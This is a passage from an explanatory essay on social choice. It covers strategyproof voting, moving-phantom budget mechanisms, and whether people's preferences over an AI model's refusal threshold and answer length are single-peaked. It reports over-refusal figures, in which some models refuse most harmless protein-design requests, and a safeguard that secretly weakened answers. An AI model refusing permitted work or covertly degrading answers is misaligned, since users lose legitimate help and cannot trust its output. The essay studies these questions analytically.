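4. Any three winning coalitions must share a member, or they could get all three applicants rejected. It follows that the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins. If it didn't, everyone outside the overlap would form a winning coalition, and no one would belong to all three.
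5. The overlap of all winning coalitions therefore wins too. It has only one member, because for any person, either that person alone or everyone else together must be a winning coalition. That member is the dictator.

Steps 1 and 2 are examples of what Nehring and Puppe call conditional entailment. They proved that every strategyproof and onto rule is dictatorial exactly when such steps lead from every property to every other. This condition holds for every ring except one with four options, which is equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. It also holds whenever a group choosing among three or more applicants must hire at least one and reject at least one.

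Adding a different constraint can make an anonymous rule very lopsided. Suppose the group must hire at least one of Dan, Eva and Finn, but can't hire both Dan and Eva because they are related. The shares of the vote that Dan and Eva need must add up to at least 1, or both could win. The shares that all three need must add up to at most 1, or all three could lose. Finn's share must therefore be 0, so the group has to hire Finn if even one person wants to.

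The general results depend on what we ask of the rule.

- **Treating all properties alike.** A strategyproof, onto and non-dictatorial rule can use the same winning coalitions for every property only in a median space, and only with at least three people.
- **Treating all people alike.** Anonymous rules exist for every number of people exactly when at least one option is a *median point*, meaning that it has a median with any two others. That option can serve as a default, and the outcome has a property that the default lacks only if everybody's peak has it. Some spaces without a median point still have anonymous rules, but only for odd numbers of people.

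Nehring and Puppe proved in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* that a strategyproof and onto rule can be efficient only if it is almost dictatorial or the options form a median space with at most two dimensions, where a tree counts as one dimension. In an almost dictatorial rule, one person can settle at least one issue alone and can impose at least one of the two answers on every other issue. If the options are pairs of points, one from each of two trees, the only anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rule is a majority vote on every issue, with an odd number of people.

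Nehring and Puppe give the example of choosing a location in a city with a grid of streets and a lake. If the lake only cuts into the edge of the grid, the locations can still form a two-dimensional median space. If streets surround the lake, the locations don't form such a space, and every efficient strategyproof rule is almost dictatorial.

Logical links between questions cause similar trouble. Suppose a jury must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. One juror answers yes to everything, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and a third accepts only that the defendant broke it. Majorities then find that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable. The only anonymous strategyproof rule affirms a statement exactly when every juror affirms it.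 Nehring and Puppe point out that this rule is inefficient. If half the jurors accept only the contract's validity and the other half accept only the breach, the rule rejects all three statements, even though every juror might prefer affirming all of them.

### Moving phantoms

In Part II, Nehring and Puppe consider budgets divided among items in whole units, where people may care about the items in any proportion. Each person's satisfaction is a sum of separate terms, one for each item, and each additional unit spent on an item adds no more satisfaction than the previous one. With three or more items, every strategyproof and onto rule for these preferences is dictatorial.

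Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) avoid this result in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* by allowing a much narrower range of preferences. They assume that everybody wants to minimise the total gap between their ideal shares and the actual ones, as Ana did at the start of this section. A person's ideal division then determines their whole preference, and more rules are strategyproof.

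Their *moving-phantom mechanisms* use the same *n* + 1 phantoms for every item. All the phantoms start at 0, so the median of the phantoms and the reports is 0 for each item. The phantoms then rise continuously, each on a path the designer fixed in advance, and the medians rise with them. The phantoms stop when the medians add up to 1, and those medians are the budget.

In the *independent markets* mechanism, the phantoms move at evenly spaced speeds. With three people, they are at 0, *s*, 2*s* and 3*s*, where *s* rises from 0 to at most 1/3. In the opening example, each item has reports of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its median rises to 0.1 and stays there until *s* reaches 0.1. After that, the median equals *s*. The three medians add up to 1 when *s* is 1/3, so each item gets a third of the budget.

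Scaling up the medians gave the same result, as would any rule that treats all people and all items alike, because the three proposals are symmetric. The two rules differ in their incentives. If Ana honestly reports her other ideal of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the independent markets mechanism still gives each item a third, so she gains nothing by reporting 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead.

The general proof has two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where they were when Ana was honest. As with any phantom median, her lie either leaves an item's median unchanged or moves it further from her ideal, so if the medians move by a total of *d*, her total gap grows by *d*. The medians may no longer add up to 1, but their sum is off by at most *d*. In the second step, the phantoms move to correct the sum. The medians that shift all move in the same direction, by a total of at most *d*. This reduces her gap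 by at most *d*, so she ends up no better off than if she had been honest.

This proof relies on measuring a voter's dissatisfaction by the sum of the gaps between her ideal and the outcome. Suppose there are only two voters, Ana with ideal (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and Ben with ideal (0, 0.5, 0.5). Under independent markets, the outcome is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If Ana reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead, the outcome becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Her total gap is 0.2 either way, but the sum of the squared gaps falls from 0.02 to 0.015. If she minds one large gap more than two small ones with the same total, she has a reason to lie.

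### The price of proportional budgets

If two people want to spend the whole budget on parks and a third wants to spend it all on roads, the independent markets mechanism gives parks two-thirds and roads one-third. Whenever each person wants to fund only one item, it divides the money in proportion to the number of people who support each item. This property, *single-minded proportionality*, extends the proportionality of evenly spaced phantoms on a line to more than two items.

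But the independent markets mechanism can be inefficient. If two people have ideals of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it chooses (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Another moving-phantom mechanism raises the phantoms from 0 to 1 one at a time. It is always efficient and minimises the sum of everyone's gaps, but it gives parks the whole budget in the example with two supporters of parks and one of roads.

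No mechanism can combine the advantages of both. Brandt and colleagues proved that no rule for these preferences is strategyproof, efficient and single-minded proportional, as cited in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026). *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) notes that the three properties are compatible under a different model of preferences, in which a person judges a budget by whichever item gets the smallest fraction of what they wanted for it.

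Cembrano and colleagues calculated how much proportionality can reduce people's total satisfaction with a budget. They measure a person's satisfaction by how much of the budget goes where that person would have put it. With *n* people, the highest possible total is, in the worst case, *n*/(2√*n* − 1) times the total under the best proportional rule. This ratio is 1.8 for nine people and about 5.3 for 100. In terms of the number of items, *m*, the worst-case ratio is (√*m* + 1)/2, which is 2 for nine items.

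Their own mechanism, *UtilProp*, achieves both bounds and is strategyproof. It raises the phantoms one at a time, but stops them at different, evenly spaced levels. Its total is always at least as high as that of any other proportional moving-phantom mechanism. In the wasteful example, it chooses (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the division that both people preferred to the one from independent markets.

Single-minded proportionality doesn't cover people who want to fund several items. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) therefore compares each outcome with the average of all the proposals. For three items, it presents a moving-phantom mechanism whose total gap from the average is never more than about two-thirds. No strategyproof rule can guarantee a gap below one-half.

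Cembrano and colleagues also studied a stronger requirement, *decomposability*, which holds if the money can be divided equally among the people so that each person's portion goes only to items whose total funding doesn't exceed that person's ideal. They proved that no strategyproof rule that treats all items alike always meets this requirement. Some strategyproof rules that treat all people alike and all items alike are not moving-phantom mechanisms, but none of those that Cembrano and colleagues discuss is single-minded proportional.

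## Is a refusal threshold single-peaked?

The theorems in the earlier sections apply only when people's preferences have the right shape, so we have to check them for each kind of decision. One example is how readily an AI model should refuse requests that could be dangerous. Suppose a developer's software gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the model declines any request that scores at or above a *refusal threshold* *t*. A lower threshold makes the model stricter. The developer could ask many people which threshold they want and adopt the median answer.

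Honesty would be everyone's best reply if five premises held:

1. One setting, on an ordered scale, applies to everyone.
2. Each person has a settled favourite on that scale.
3. Each person's satisfaction falls as the setting moves away from their favourite on either side.
4. Nobody's view of the setting depends on how the developer chooses other settings.
5. A person's report affects this setting and nothing else they care about.

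Any other setting that people share, such as the usual length of a model's answers, would have to meet the same premises.

### One scale for everyone

A good reason not to let users pick their own thresholds is that a harmful answer can hurt people who never used the model, and someone planning an attack would choose the most permissive setting.

Developers nevertheless use more than one threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to vetted users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions separate boundaries for users under 18, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes more conservative treatment for accounts the company considers higher-risk.

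People could still vote on a separate threshold for each group of users and each field. The result would be a coordinatewise median instead of a median on one line, which makes the fourth premise more important. The voters would also have to include people outside each group, since they bear much of the risk.

The premise also requires the settings to have an order. Lowering a threshold makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, so it answers fewer harmful ones and turns away more harmless ones. If models differed only in their thresholds, the ones that refused the most harmless requests would answer the fewest harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from older generations, and found almost no correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). On one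 benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Leading models show a similar pattern. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, a third of them harmless, and on 15 further prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the models.

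| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.20 refused about the same share of harmless requests, but one let through most of the harmful requests and the other let through none. They differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and adjusting the refusal threshold can't change that.

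These comparisons are between different models, but the vote would set the threshold of a single model, with everything else held fixed. Comparing successive versions of one model comes closer to this. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the usual response changed from an answer to a refusal on 23 of the 141 prompts and never changed the other way. Lowering the threshold would also change responses only in that direction. A threshold describes GPT-5.5 less well, because its refusals don't follow the benchmark's order of risk. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones.

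Newer models show both kinds of change. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor on both counts. Voters can only choose among the trade-offs that a given system offers, not improve the system itself.

### A model of the trade-off

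The third premise is what makes preferences single-peaked, and a simple model gives a reason to expect it to hold. The model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful. Harmful requests have scores with density *f*(*s*), and harmless ones have scores with density *g*(*s*). A person puts a cost *a* on each harmful request the model answers and a cost *b* on each harmless one it refuses. The expected loss per request at threshold *t* is

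*L*(*t*) = *ah* ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) d*s* + *b*(1 − *h*) ∫ₜ¹ *g*(*s*) d*s*.

If the threshold rises slightly, the model starts answering requests that score *t*. The loss then changes at the rate

*L*′(*t*) = *ah f*(*t*) − *b*(1 − *h*) *g*(*t*).

The first term is the cost of the extra harmful answers, and the second is the saving from refusing fewer harmless requests. Raising the threshold helps as long as the ratio of harmful to harmless requests at that score, *hf*(*t*)/((1 − *h*)*g*(*t*)), is below *b*/*a*. If this ratio rises with the score, it can cross *b*/*a* only once. The loss falls up to that point and rises after it, so the person's preferences are single-peaked. (If the ratio never reaches *b*/*a*, or is always above it, the favourite is at an end of the scale.)

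Suppose a tenth of requests are harmful, *f*(*s*) = 2*s* and *g*(*s*) = 2(1 − *s*). Harmful requests then tend to have high scores and harmless ones low scores, with a good deal of overlap. The loss is

*L*(*t*) = 0.1*at*² + 0.9*b*(1 − *t*)²,

which is lowest at *t* = 9/(9 + *a*/*b*). The table shows the favourite thresholds of three people and what each would mean for 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

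| Cost ratio *a*/*b* | Favourite threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 81 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 25 | 225 |
| 81 | 0.1 | 1 | 729 |

The three disagree widely, but all have single-peaked preferences. Their median favourite is 0.5, which is the favourite of the person with the middle cost ratio.

The losses can differ between requests. It is enough that the person judges the expected loss from answering, relative to the expected loss from refusing, to rise with the score.

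### When the middle is worst

That condition fails if attackers learn to disguise harmful requests to get low scores. Suppose the developer is choosing between thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the requests that score between them are as follows.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5 | 100 |

Someone might think that answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 20 harmful answers, which this person considers as bad as 200 needless refusals, but prevents only 100 needless refusals. Raising it again to 0.8 adds 5 harmful answers, as bad as 50 needless refusals, and prevents another 100. This second change makes up for only half of the first loss, so the person ranks 0.2 first, 0.8 second and 0.5 last. Like the office newcomer with two peaks, this person could sometimes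 gain by lying about their preferences under the median rule.

The developer can fix this by recalibrating the score to equal the share of harmful requests among those the software can't distinguish. The ratio of harmful to harmless requests then necessarily rises with the score. Attackers will look for new disguises, so the developer will have to keep recalibrating.

Recalibration doesn't help when people disagree about which requests are harmful. If requests scored from 0.2 to 0.5 are mostly about drugs and those from 0.5 to 0.8 are mostly about hacking, someone who worries much more about drugs than hacking could have the same two-peaked ranking even if no requests are disguised. Recalibrating the score to suit this person would make it unsuitable for someone with the opposite worries.

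To measure how much people disagree, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. An AI model had written the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, and the ratings broadly followed this order, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Raters disagreed most about prompts at intermediate to fairly high levels of harm, where many people would want the threshold to be. One such prompt was a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

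Some of this disagreement would be compatible with single-peaked preferences. People who had met more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, and if they rated everything higher by the same amount, they would want a lower threshold on the same scale. But Li and colleagues also found that the weight people gave to particular harms, such as harm to children, varied with traits such as their politics. These effects were small but statistically significant, and they suggest that people would order the requests somewhat differently.

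A written policy is also open to disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three AI models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

The middle can also be worst for people whose work is all or nothing. As Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step of an automated research workflow stops the whole workflow. Suppose a biologist's project involves requests that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The project fails at a threshold of 0.5 just as it does at 0.1, but the higher threshold allows more of other people's harmful requests. The biologist may well prefer either a permissive model or a very strict one to one in between. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 refused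 about 35% of long tasks, switching to an older model partway through.

### How people rate refusals

Changing the threshold alters which requests a model refuses, but a developer can also change how the model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied five kinds of response, from a full answer to a flat refusal. Each of 480 participants in the United States read and rated eight exchanges with chatbots. The questions sounded neutral, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Participants imagined having an innocent motive for four questions and a malicious one for the other four.

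The chatbot answered in full in half of the exchanges. In the other half, it gave one vague partial answer, one refusal with a reason, one refusal that offered related information, and one flat refusal. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
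| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

On average, people liked a half-answer better than any refusal. This counts against the idea that most people prefer both extremes to something in between, but it doesn't show that individuals have single-peaked preferences. Average ratings can have one peak even when most individuals' ratings have two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate three settings.

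| | Strict | Middle | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **5.0** | **4.3** |

The average is highest in the middle, although Ana and Ben both like the middle least. Single-peaked preferences can also produce an average that is lowest in the middle. If one person rates the settings 7, 3 and 1 and another rates them 1, 3 and 7, the averages are 4, 3 and 4.

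We also can't recover individual rankings from this study, because each participant saw each kind of refusal only once, and always on a different topic. A low rating might therefore reflect the topic instead of the response. The design suited the researchers' purpose of comparing the responses across the whole group without letting participants learn what to expect.

Even the order of the five responses is uncertain. Participants thought a refusal with an alternative complied with the request slightly more than a refusal with a reason did. If the responses are ordered by perceived compliance, average satisfaction dips at the refusal with an alternative, below the responses on either side. The dip is only 0.06 points, too small to mean much, but it shows that whether satisfaction looks single-peaked can depend on how the designer orders the responses.

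Rating a response is also different from choosing a policy. Participants rated their satisfaction with replies to their own imagined questions, and they preferred full answers even when their imagined motives were malicious. A person might enjoy getting a full answer and still want a strict threshold for the public.

Participants may also have liked the partial answers because they didn't notice that anything was missing. Nothing in the partial answers indicated that they were incomplete, yet participants rated them as more transparent than any of the refusals. People who know about such a practice can react differently. Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that secretly weakened some answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that an open switch to a weaker model would have been far better, even if it happened ten times as often, because users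 would otherwise suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. Someone who agrees might rank a full answer first, an open refusal second and a secretly weakened answer last.

### Whether people have a settled favourite

All of this assumes that people have preferences about refusals before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the ratings developers collect to train AI models often reflect no stable preference. They looked for people who had rated identical or very similar material more than once. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

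They also reanalysed the harm ratings that Li and colleagues had collected. For prompts they judged equivalent in meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, so these differences matter more than random errors, which would largely cancel in a big group. For 18.6% of prompts, removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A median of reported thresholds could shift in the same way, depending on how many voters had no firm view.

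Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Their evidence is limited, since the analysis of wording used only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered three of those pairs equivalent, but people may reasonably see differences between the prompts. They accept that many ratings, especially those of clear differences in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

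Rating one prompt is also a different task from choosing a threshold. A person could rate individual prompts inconsistently and still be sure that models refuse too much. But a threshold of 0.5 means nothing to most people, so they might make up an answer on the spot. They would find it easier to choose between consequences, such as 25 harmful answers and 225 needless refusals, or 81 harmful answers and 9 needless refusals.

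If people's preferences are unstable, the median outcome depends on how the developer words the question, and strategyproofness doesn't protect against that. The instability doesn't give anyone a reason to lie, since a person with no favourite has nothing to misreport.

### Other settings and other stakes

The threshold a person wants also depends on what happens after a refusal. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's view that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal. If this fallback halves the cost of refusing a harmless request, a person in the model above whose cost ratio was 9 now has a ratio of 18, and their favourite threshold falls from 0.5 to one third.

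Whether users can see the safeguards also matters, because a person might accept a strict threshold with visible safeguards but not with hidden ones, or the reverse. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's apology for the hidden safeguards in Fable 5, in which the company explained that visible ones are easier to get around and so would have to block more harmless requests for a while.

The choice of threshold also depends on the model's abilities. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models, and accepted that its safeguards would keep blocking some harmless uses.

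These dependencies needn't prevent honest reporting if the developer fixes everything else first, tells people what it has chosen, and asks only about the threshold. But the reports would then apply only to that model and its safeguards, so the developer would have to ask again after each major change. If people voted on several settings at once, they would face Ana's problem with heating and humidity from the section on several dimensions, where she had to predict one vote to answer the other.

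The last premise depends mostly on how the developer runs the vote. Suppose users believe asking for a permissive model will mark their accounts as higher-risk. Someone who wants a threshold of 0.9 might report 0.5 to avoid suspicion, even though this could make the model stricter than they want. If the reports are public, a company that sells security tools might report whatever looks responsible. Secret ballots that the developer keeps separate from user accounts would remove both motives.

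Complaints about individual refusals don't meet this premise. Anthropic invites users to flag requests that its safeguards have blocked by mistake, which is a sensible way to find errors. But a user who wants a block lifted has a reason to call it a mistake whether or not it was one, so these complaints are a poor guide to the threshold people want.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

To test the third premise directly, researchers would have people rank several thresholds from best to worst. No published study appears to have collected full rankings for refusal settings.

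If people ranked five thresholds at random, say 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, about 13% of them would produce a single-peaked ranking, as with the five office temperatures. That would be about 27 out of 200 people. The researchers would have to fix the order of the thresholds in advance.

Each participant would see how the five settings affect the same 1,000 requests, including examples that the model answers at one setting and refuses at the next. The researchers should ask which setting participants want for everyone, with the model and its other settings held fixed. They should also shuffle the list of settings. Otherwise, anyone who copied the settings in the order shown would pass, because a ranking from strictest to most permissive is single-peaked.

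A pass rate above 13% would show only that the rankings aren't random. If 60% of people passed, the other 40% might still have a reason to lie under the median rule. The researchers should therefore look at how the rankings fail. Many rankings with 0.5 in last place would suggest all-or-nothing work or a dislike of compromise, while failures scattered across the scale would look more like carelessness.

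Asking everyone twice, some weeks apart and in different words, would help to separate the two and would also test the second premise. Small slips affect some people's results more than others'. Someone whose true ranking is 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 still passes after swapping any two adjacent entries, while someone whose true ranking is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 fails after three of the four possible swaps. A single round of rankings could therefore make people with extreme views look less single-peaked than they are.

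## Is a verbosity level single-peaked?

A *verbosity level* sets how long and detailed a model's answers are. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a control with three values for developers who use the company's models. Low gives terse answers, medium is the default, and high gives the detail that suits audits, teaching or handing work over. A control could also have five levels. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rated AI answers on several five-point scales.

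The levels have an obvious order, but the length of an answer at any level depends on the request. A question about tax law needs a longer answer than a question about today's date. Someone who votes for a level is therefore choosing a policy for many requests.

### Why an intermediate length might be best

The first few sentences of an answer usually contain what the reader most needs, and each further sentence adds less. The time it takes to read them keeps rising. As an illustration, suppose a person's satisfaction with an answer of *w* words is

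*u*(*w*) = *b* ln *w* − *cw*,

where *b* measures how much they value detail and *c* how much they mind reading. Satisfaction changes at the rate *b*/*w* − *c*, which is positive below *b*/*c* words and negative above. The person has a single peak at *b*/*c*. If this is 100 words for Ana, 300 for Ben and 900 for Carla, the median is 300. If the developer offered only lengths from 20 to 80 words, all three would want the longest.

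Suppose a verbosity level multiplies the length of every answer by the same factor. With satisfaction of this form, a person's average satisfaction over all their requests also has a single peak, even if they value detail more for some requests than for others. With other forms, the average may have more than one peak. In the next example, half of Ana's requests are for quick facts and half are for reports that she forwards to clients.

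| Ana's satisfaction | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick facts | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Reports | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **4** | **6** |

Her preferences are single-peaked for each kind of request, but medium is her least favourite level overall because medium answers are too long for quick facts and too short for clients. Under the median rule, she could sometimes gain by lying if she has to vote on one level for everything. We therefore need to know how much the length people want varies between requests, as well as between people.

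### What users choose

The largest body of evidence comes from Arena, a website where people submit a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. They can pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of users' tastes to 115,396 of these comparisons. In this model, a user's satisfaction is a sum of terms for the answer's style, its accuracy (as judged by another AI model) and which model wrote it. The term for length is *β* times the logarithm of length, measured in standard deviations, and *β* varies from user to user.

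The average *β* is 0.39, so when two answers differ in length by one standard deviation but are otherwise alike, an average user picks the longer one 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, the longer answer is then roughly three times as long as the other. About 9% of users have a negative *β* and prefer shorter answers.

Tastes also vary with the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues used each prompt's text to calculate three scores that help predict how winning answers differ in style from losing ones. When the second score rises by one standard deviation, the longer answer's win rate increases from 60% to 66%. When the score falls by the same amount, their estimates imply that about a third of users prefer the shorter answer.

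None of this shows whether people have a favourite length somewhere in the middle. The term *β* times length always rises with length if *β* is positive and always falls if *β* is negative. Every user in the model is therefore single-peaked, with a peak at one end of any bounded scale, but this follows from the formula and not from the votes. The formula would fit a straight line whether people liked 400 words best or least.

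Adding a term equal to *γ* times the square of the log length would let the line curve. A negative *γ* would indicate a peak and a positive *γ* a dip, if the turning point lay within the range of lengths people saw. *γ* would have to vary between users too, because the average can have a peak even when some users have dips. The Arena votes are public, so researchers could try this now.

If we took the straight lines literally, 91% of users would vote for the longest setting and 9% for the shortest. The median rule would then be a majority vote between the two ends, and the longest setting would win. Evenly spaced phantoms would put the level about nine-tenths of the way up. Nobody would have a reason to lie under either rule. But hardly anyone wants a book-length reply to every question, so the lines must bend somewhere. They may or may not bend within the range of levels a developer would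 offer.

The 9% figure is also ambiguous. Fradkin and colleagues treated each comparison as independent, so they can't separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes. It could mean that 9% of people always prefer shorter answers, or that everybody prefers them 9% of the time. In the second case, users might hardly disagree about the best level.

### Requests for shorter and longer answers

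Repeated ratings from the same people help to separate these possibilities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw answers from up to four models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for its other measured features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen.

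Participants differed in how much they rewarded length, and these differences persisted across conversations. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people have a negative weight, which matches the Arena estimate. This supports the view that a small minority really prefers shorter answers. But Chen and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of length, so their ratings analysis can't reveal a peak either.

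Participants' written comments reveal more about the shape of their preferences. Using text-matching rules, the researchers found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once. The true shares are probably higher, because a human coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

A request for a shorter answer suggests that the answer was longer than the person's peak for that question, and a request for a longer one suggests that it was too short. Someone who finds 100 words too few and 800 too many for similar questions must have a peak in between. Counting such people would be a simple test for interior peaks, though it would miss anyone who doesn't complain.

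People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The relative importance they gave to seven abstract qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict this weight. So a developer who wants to know how long answers should be has to ask about length directly. The question should also describe the kind of request, since participants rewarded length more when their prompts were longer and when the topic was controversial.

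### The length people want and the length that helps them

A medium length may be best for some purposes even if people don't ask for it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge whether an AI model had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained planted errors. Participants spotted an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

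We would expect this pattern from an interior peak, but it concerns how well people check an answer, not which length they want. It is also uncertain, because seven wrong answers are spread over three lengths, so each length's figure depends on only a few questions, and the confidence intervals overlap. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI help with note-taking in which people preferred more help but did better on a test after an intermediate amount.

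In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) examined 1,718 points in 152 undergraduates' conversations with an AI tutor where the student was still confused after an earlier explanation. They compared the length of the tutor's next answer with the student's reply. Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds of apparent understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Students seemed to understand after 16.2% of answers in the shortest quarter and 6.1% in the longest quarter.

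Longer answers may not have caused the confusion, because harder questions tend to need longer answers. Sharmin and colleagues also counted moving to a new topic as a sign of understanding, although a student who has given up may do the same. Even if longer answers do cause confusion, we can't tell from this where the peak is, because the tutor's answers averaged 442 words and the best length could be well below that.

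These studies involved different people and tasks and measured different things, so their results don't establish a single curve on which extra words help when answers have about 57 words and hurt when they have more than 400. The Arena votes don't fit such a curve, since answers there averaged 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, and longer ones still tended to win. A class that voted on its tutor's verbosity might vote honestly and still choose a length that was bad for learning.

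### Length, accuracy and format

Longer answers often differ from shorter ones in other ways people care about. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked lawyers to compare AI answers, written at three levels of quality, to 30 legal tasks. The better answer was almost always the longer one. To separate length from quality, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in some pairs with a new version that was longer than the "excellent" one. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs made 300 of these new comparisons. The excellent answers won 70.3% of the original comparisons but 43.7% of the new ones.

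Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance. This assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else relevant changed. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so the result doesn't show that lawyers like length for its own sake.

In the original comparisons, the size of the gap in length had no detectable effect on the result. The better answer won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If satisfaction kept rising with length, bigger gaps should have mattered more. Satisfaction may level off or fall, or the lawyers may have taken the longer answer as the more thorough one without caring how much longer it was. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need at least three lengths of the same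 answer and a full ranking from each lawyer.

The links between length and other features also make it doubtful that preferences are separable. Headings and tables make a long answer easier to skim, so someone might want 800 words with headings but only 200 without them. If users voted on length and format separately, this person would have to predict the result of one vote to decide how to cast the other, as Ana did with heating and humidity. The model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted can't test for this, because separability is another of its assumptions. For any given prompt, it adds the value of length to the value of each formatting feature.

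By the same estimates, an average user picks an answer with a perfect accuracy score over one scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time, and would narrowly prefer the less accurate answer if it were three times as long. One possible reason is that people use length as a clue to quality. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. People who vote for longer answers may want more information, and a developer could lengthen the answers without adding any. Fixing the other settings before the vote would deal with the interaction between length and format, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about what longer answers contain.

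### A setting for each user

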